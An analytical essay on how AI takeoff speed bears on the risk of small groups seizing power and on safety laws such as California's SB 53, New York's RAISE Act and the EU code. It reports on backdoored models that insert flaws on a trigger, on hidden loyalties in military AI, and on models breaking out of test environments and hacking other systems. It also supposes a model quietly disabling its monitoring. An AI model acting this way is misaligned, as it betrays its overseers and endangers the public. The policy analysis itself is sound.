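Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot needs 50 officers and each has a 95% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If obedient AI does the work of 45 of them, only five people can still refuse, and the chance that all five cooperate is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

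Real officers watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent. The decisions of copies of one AI system would be even less independent. If its developers had reliably trained it to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, and an automated army might be harder to misuse than a human one. The risk of a small group taking power therefore depends heavily on whom the AI obeys and who decides that.

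### AI that obeys the leader

The simplest danger the paper describes is that a head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. The AI has to be good enough to do those jobs, but it does not have to be better than anyone else's AI. In an army, it also needs drones or robots to control. A system two years behind the best could be enough if it ran the units around the capital and the rest of the army could not organise against them.

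A small group could take power even in a takeoff lasting ten years. The extra time would let a legislature require military AI to put the law above a commander's orders. It would also let a leader automate in small steps, each of which might save money or soldiers' lives.

Existing rules mostly address problems other than a small group using AI to take power. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That requirement helps against weapons that act on their own, but not when the person exercising the judgment is planning a coup.

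In the post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks found it reassuring that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". That is a reason to doubt that AI would seize power for itself, but someone planning a coup would prefer an AI with no aims of its own.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI company's leaders, or a few of its engineers, could also build a model that is secretly loyal to them. Davidson and colleagues describe military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army deploys them. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, so the army would not need to deploy the first model itself.

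Developers can already train a model to do part of what a hidden loyalty would require. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment resembles a hidden loyalty more than accidental misalignment, because the researchers deliberately added the fault, as a plotter would. However, inserting weaknesses into code is far simpler than secretly helping someone take over a country.

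A hidden loyalty doesn't require a lead over other companies either, as long as the right customers use the AI. A fast takeoff would still help the plotters, because a company releasing a new model every few weeks would have little time to inspect each one. In a slow takeoff, auditors would have years to develop better tests, and the plotters' colleagues would have more chances to notice something odd. But colleagues would become less of a safeguard as AI took over the company's work, which can happen gradually.

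### How much does a lead matter?

The paper's remaining danger is exclusive access to advanced AI, which depends much more on takeoff speed. Senior people in a company or government might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy. They could use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. In a fast takeoff, a project with a slight lead could become unbeatable within months, while in a slow one its rivals would have nearly the same abilities.

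Christiano relied on this point when he argued against a sudden decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that if one project's AI could dominate the world, someone else could have spent less, earlier, on a system that gave them a large military advantage. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied that this argument fails if the later system is the one that improves itself explosively, because a system from six months earlier would not have done 95% of that. Christiano answered that if one system could race ahead in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have done it first.

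Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether heavy investment wipes out leads. Yudkowsky pointed to the chipmaker TSMC, which had an advantage even though its competitors were investing billions. Christiano guessed that Nvidia's lead in AI chips would not last, and pointed to how quickly Google had caught up. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. This single case is evidence against assuming that rivals quickly close any valuable gap.

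Even in a slow takeoff, progress could be fast enough for a short lead to be a large advantage. Christiano has compared a 12-month lead in such a world to having aeroplanes 30 years early, which implies progress about 30 times as fast as normal.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to use this kind of reasoning against the gradualists. Even assuming for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more. He was mainly concerned with misaligned AI rather than human plotters, but the argument about leads applies to both.

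His evidence was military history. He borrowed the rating system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of around 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in that era, then a three-year lead would be enough if technology advanced 10 times as fast, and a lead of about four months would be enough if it advanced 100 times as fast.

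Kokotajlo thought the leader would not have to out-innovate everyone else combined, because it could use all the public discoveries while keeping its own secret. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he argued that far more leaks from a whole economy than from a single project. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

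In his scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates to 15–150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That range seems to be wrong. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to only 5–50 years, and the lower end is well short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

He found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo said that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead in a field that produces 100 a year. If the field speeds up tenfold, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead. He compared this to two cars that a strong wind pushes along equally. The distance between them may grow a little, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

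A simple model shows what a leader would need instead. Suppose one project makes a fixed share of all important discoveries and keeps them secret, while everyone shares the rest. Its lead, measured in years of progress at the normal pace, equals its share times the speed-up in progress times the number of years elapsed. The table shows how long the project would take to build a lead of 30 normal years, starting with no lead.

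| Leader's secret share of progress | 10 times normal speed | 30 times | 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive lead. In this model, that is plausible at the higher speeds of progress, but at 10 times normal speed the company would have to keep its secrets for a decade. Faster progress makes a decisive lead easier mainly because the company doesn't have to keep its secrets for as long.

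A leading AI project's advantage may not last even a year. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated the labs. If so, the leading American project may have a smaller lead over China than its published models suggest, though the stolen secrets would not help the American public.

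### States, companies and coalitions

Christiano's main objection to the 2019 argument was that a company that hoards its technology gives up income it could spend on more research, so it falls behind companies that sell theirs. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support a project for years. DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But if AI made the economy grow extremely fast, the investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next.

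A small group can raise money for AI and still keep its methods secret. A company can sell access to an AI without revealing how it works, much as Google sells advertising around its search engine without publishing the code. A government can do this even more easily, by taxing the whole growing economy and spending the money on a secret project.

Rivals might also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo doubted they would manage it, because they would have to keep their discoveries from leaking to the leader, and because the second to tenth strongest countries rarely unite against the strongest. Another objection, from the discussion of his post, seems harder to answer. In the battleship era, a better design gave a country only a brief advantage, because every country with enough shipyards soon switched to the new type. A lasting lead in AI might likewise depend less on secret ideas than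 on chips and power stations, which rivals can see being built.

Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that a company could take over the US government from inside, through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery", without having to fight it.

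That reply matters more for coups than for world conquest. Plotters need an advantage only over the courts, the opposition and the rest of the army in their own country, and it could be much smaller than a 30-year lead over the whole world. A president can also be dangerous with an AI model that anybody can buy, by combining it with something only a state has, such as a national surveillance system. The danger from exclusive access therefore doesn't strictly require a fast takeoff, although it depends on speed more than the other dangers do.

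### Does competition prevent abuse?

Sacks saw competition as a protection against a small group taking power. He wrote that "multiple strong private sector players" make it harder for corporate and state power to combine, while a winner-take-all market makes "Orwellian outcomes" more likely.

Sacks has a good case against the danger of one dominant company. The clustering of models he described in 2025 was evidence that this danger was low at the time. If five companies have similar models, the head of one cannot easily use exclusive abilities against the rest of the country. Rivals can examine a suspicious product, hire a worried employee and sell comparable AI to the opposition.

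Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This helps most against hidden loyalties. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of being secretly compromised. An army with one supplier has a 2% chance of losing control of all its AI. An army that divides its systems equally among five has about a 10% chance that at least one supplier is compromised, but one bad supplier would control only a fifth of the systems. The systems from the other four could resist, provided the army had not connected everything to the same command software.

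Dividing AI among five companies offers no protection if one person is entitled to command all five. In July 2025, a few weeks before Sacks's post, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four competitors: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A dispute in February 2026 tested how much a supplier can refuse. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement included similar limits.

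This gives some support to the case for competition. Anthropic was independent enough to refuse in public, which revealed what the department had asked for, and OpenAI at least felt it had to promise limits too. But competition is less useful when the buyer needs only one willing seller, and the government could punish one supplier and turn to another. If there had been only one capable company, its refusal would have been much harder to get around. A monopoly is more dangerous if its owners are willing to help, however, so neither competition nor monopoly is safe without laws that bind the buyer.

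Sacks compared the outcome he feared to the Twitter Files, internal documents that he thought exposed government censorship through a private company. If he was right, competition did not prevent that censorship, since Twitter had several strong competitors at the time, including Facebook and YouTube.

Five companies may also leave very few people in charge. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten "minds" will decide almost everything. Whoever sets the values of those models would have extraordinary influence, even if the companies never worked together. Having ten such minds is better than having one, but the people choosing their values could all live in the same country and answer to the same government.

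Some precautions against misuse make exclusive access more likely. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but they also left the National Security Agency with an ability that most of the public, including the government's political opponents, did not have. For this reason, Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the strongest systems with several independent groups. A government could give courts, legislators and outside auditors access under strict security without releasing a model to everyone, but it would have to do so while those groups could still insist on it.

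## Which safety rules assume a fast takeoff?

The slowdown argument concludes that rules against AI catastrophe are unnecessary. This is most convincing for rules that only make sense if takeoff is fast, such as some proposals from late 2026. The main texts of 2025 address more ordinary harms than the runaway, self-improving AI that City Journal implied lawmakers were trying to stop. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they make sense even without a fast takeoff.

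### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

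- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

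This threshold is far below what most people mean by a catastrophe. An accident that seriously injured 51 people could meet it, though an attack that killed ten million would harm about 200,000 times as many.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold. The act does not let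 California delay or block a model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition of catastrophic risk, which set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now uses SB 53's definition and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also adopted California's test for which models the law covers. The earlier version applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. One remaining difference is New York's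 72-hour deadline for companies to report an incident.

California's figures may spread further. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a federal bill drafted by Anthropic with nearly the same threshold.

The European Commission published the European code in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code sets no minimum number of deaths. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

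### Do the texts depend on self-improvement?

SB 53 does not mention self-improvement or superintelligence. Its findings describe the frontier of AI as "rapidly evolving", but the dangers they list are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The provision most relevant to an intelligence explosion is the duty to manage risks from internal use, since a self-improving AI would probably do much of its work inside the company that built it. But that duty also covers a model that quietly switches off its monitoring and never improves itself. New York's act has the same definition, so it does not depend on self-improvement either.

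The EU code lists self-improvement as one of several possible causes of a loss of control, along with misalignment, deception and resistance to having one's goals changed. It also tells companies to consider whether a model could automate AI research. Without these two references, companies would still have to assess all four risks that the code names. The code asks companies to estimate when their models will reach a higher level of risk than any so far, and a company that expects slow progress can give a later date.

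These rules do assume that AI can become capable enough to cause serious harm. Without that possibility, they would be pointless at any speed of progress. They become easier to follow if progress slows, because a company that releases fewer new models has fewer transparency reports to write.

### What the definitions leave out

Gradual disempowerment does not fit California's definition at all. If companies replaced nearly all their workers over ten years and governments stopped listening to the public, there might be no single incident, no deaths and no property damage. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario fits only partly, because the law could cover the final cyberattack on the power grids if an AI carried it out unsupervised, but not the years of erosion that made the attack so destructive.

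Most ways for a small group to seize power also fall outside the definition. An AI that follows a president's orders to help stage a coup is under its user's control and directed by a person. AIs with hidden loyalties are a partial exception, because military robots that turned against the army that owned them would be evading their user's control. Even then, the coup would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, so a bloodless coup could end a democracy without meeting the definition. The exclusion for lawful federal activity could matter too, since a leader might take many of the early steps legally.

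The EU code is somewhat better because it lists concentration of power as a further risk that companies should consider, though it is not one of the four they must always assess.

California's rules also have a gap in how they treat misuse. The weapons provision covers a person who uses AI to make a weapon, but the cyberattack provision applies only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. If a similar campaign did $2 billion in damage, coverage would depend on whether a few minutes of human review after hours of AI work counts as meaningful oversight. The EU code avoids this problem because its test is whether a model could enable a large attack, whoever directs it.

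The incident reports may also miss important warnings. SB 53 requires a report if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, if a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) are stolen or altered and someone is hurt, if a loss of control hurts someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Claude break-ins of 2026 involved no reported injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Based on that account, Anthropic would probably not have had to report them under SB 53, though they are some of the best evidence so far about how AI models behave when something goes wrong.

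Slow progress could worsen the problem with the computing threshold. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability falls by two thirds each year. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^26 calculations to train today, an equally dangerous one would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, and the law would not cover it. If progress at the frontier also slowed, these smaller models would soon be nearly as good as the best ones. In SB 53, California's legislature recognised that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The law orders a state department to review the definitions every year.

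### Proposals that depend on speed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down to give "risk prevention" time to keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He said the pace of progress since that summer was one of two things that had convinced him.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for federal legislation with five principles. Three of them would be useful at almost any takeoff speed: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The other two are limits on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole.

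The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period after a company finishes a new frontier model, during which it could not use that model to help build more advanced ones. Amodei does not think that models can yet build their successors without people, but thinks they could soon. He recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment that may grow longer.

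A waiting period would set a minimum time between generations of AI, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor. Each generation could still improve the next by just as much, but with a 75-day wait, a chain of models that each help build the next could go through at most about five generations a year.

An invented example shows why this matters much more in a fast takeoff. The table gives the time it takes to build ten generations if each begins with a wait during which no work gets done. In the first row, the first generation takes 180 days to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research, so the next takes half as long. In the second row, every generation takes two years to build.

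| Pace of progress | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each generation takes half as long | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Each generation takes two years | 20 years | 20.4 years | 22.1 years |

In the fast case, the tenth generation takes about eight hours without a wait, so nobody could test it properly before the next one arrived. The 75-day wait triples the time people have to respond. In the slow case, it adds only a tenth to the two years they already have with each model. The wait delays the tenth generation's benefits, such as new medicines, by about two years in both cases, but slow progress removes most of the advantage of waiting.

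The example exaggerates the effect of a wait, because researchers could keep working with older models. It also leaves out chips, factories and long training runs, which might slow the loop anyway. If those limits are strong, a legal wait is less necessary.

Members of Congress have proposed a more flexible limit. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into new models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) conclude in *The strongest AI bills yet* that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

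This power would also matter less if progress were slow, but a limit on growth would then burden companies less than a fixed wait, because it would not slow those already progressing below the limit. Companies would still have to measure and report their progress, and they might reasonably worry that officials would later lower the limit.

Most of the SAFE AI Act does not assume a fast takeoff. Government evaluators would test models inside AI companies, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. When the sponsors released an outline in November, Sara Jacobs justified it by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those break-ins had already happened, and they would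 be concerning even if AI never improved again.

The bill would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model, but most other measures would start after 18 months. That would be too late in the fast example above, where all ten generations would exist by then.

Some people use "pacing" to mean limiting when AI reaches a certain level rather than how fast it improves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears. A rule against building superintelligence before 2035, for example, would have no effect if nobody could build it until 2045. It would matter if companies could build it in 2028, even if they had got there in small steps.

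The case for speed limits therefore depends on disputed evidence. METR found that AI has helped nearly double the rate at which Anthropic's models improve, which supports the case. OpenAI's steep loss curve supports it much less if the curve mostly shows a company catching up after two bad years, as gw suggested.

### Which measures fit which risks?

The next table lists measures for each of the main risks, including some that no current law requires. The last column compares how valuable each measure would be in a slow takeoff and a fast one, based on judgement rather than measurement.

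| Risk | Measure | How far its value depends on takeoff speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI | Testing and outside evaluators, including for internal use | Slightly. Faults matter at any speed, but evaluators need time to find them |
| Misaligned AI | Waiting periods and limits on capability growth | Heavily. They do little if progress is already slow |
| Biological misuse | Model safeguards and checks on orders for genetic material | Very little. The danger depends on what models can do and who has them |
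| Biological misuse | Vaccines, treatments and better ventilation | Little, though they may come too late in a fast takeoff |
| Cyber misuse | Early access for defenders and more people to fix flaws | Moderately. Slow progress gives them time to clear the backlog |
| Gradual disempowerment | Taxes on AI and rules that keep people in important decisions | Little. Incremental automation is the problem they address |
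| Seizure of power | Military AI that puts the law above a commander's orders | Little. A leader can misuse AI that is not the best available |
| Seizure of power | Access to the strongest AI for courts, legislators and auditors | Considerably. A short lead is worth more when progress is fast |

Only the second row loses most of its value in a slow takeoff. An official convinced that takeoff would last 20 years would have good reason to drop waiting periods, but would still have to consider the rest of the table. The measures against disempowerment might even become more important, because AI would be replacing people a few jobs at a time over a longer period.

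### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

Slow progress gives lawmakers a good reason to wait. Rules based on early guesses can address the wrong risks and be hard to repeal. Computing thresholds are an example. Rohit Krishnan pointed out that companies released models above one of them with little safety training, and no disaster followed. If the most dangerous systems are 15 years away, legislators can see what AI does and which safeguards work, then write better rules later, without burdening useful products in the meantime. This argument is stronger than the claim that there is nothing to regulate, and it fits with the view that gradual progress lets people learn from failures.

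The argument for waiting for more evidence is strongest against rules that would do great harm if they were mistaken, such as licensing or strict limits on growth. It is weak against reporting rules, because lawmakers who want to follow the evidence need someone to collect it, and companies know far more than the public about their unreleased models. SB 53 is largely a law for collecting evidence, so people who want to wait have more reason than most to support it, and perhaps to widen its narrow definition of an incident.

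Some protections also take years to build. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it takes effect in January 2027, even though it mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Developing vaccines, replacing old software or training enough independent auditors could take much longer.

How long people can safely wait depends on how sure they are about when the danger will arrive. Suppose a protection takes four years to build, and the danger has a 10% chance of arriving within four years and a 50% chance of arriving within ten. If people start today, there is a 10% chance that the protection will come too late. If they wait three years, it will be ready in year seven, and the chance of being too late will be 30%, assuming the probability rises steadily between those dates. The delay triples the chance of being too late, even though the danger is as likely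 as not to be more than ten years away.

An agency could in principle limit capability growth within months of seeing progress accelerate, but only if it already had legal authority, access to companies' unreleased models and a reliable way to measure how fast they were improving. METR's researchers found in 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, so an agency that waited for a sudden acceleration before learning to detect one might not notice it in time.
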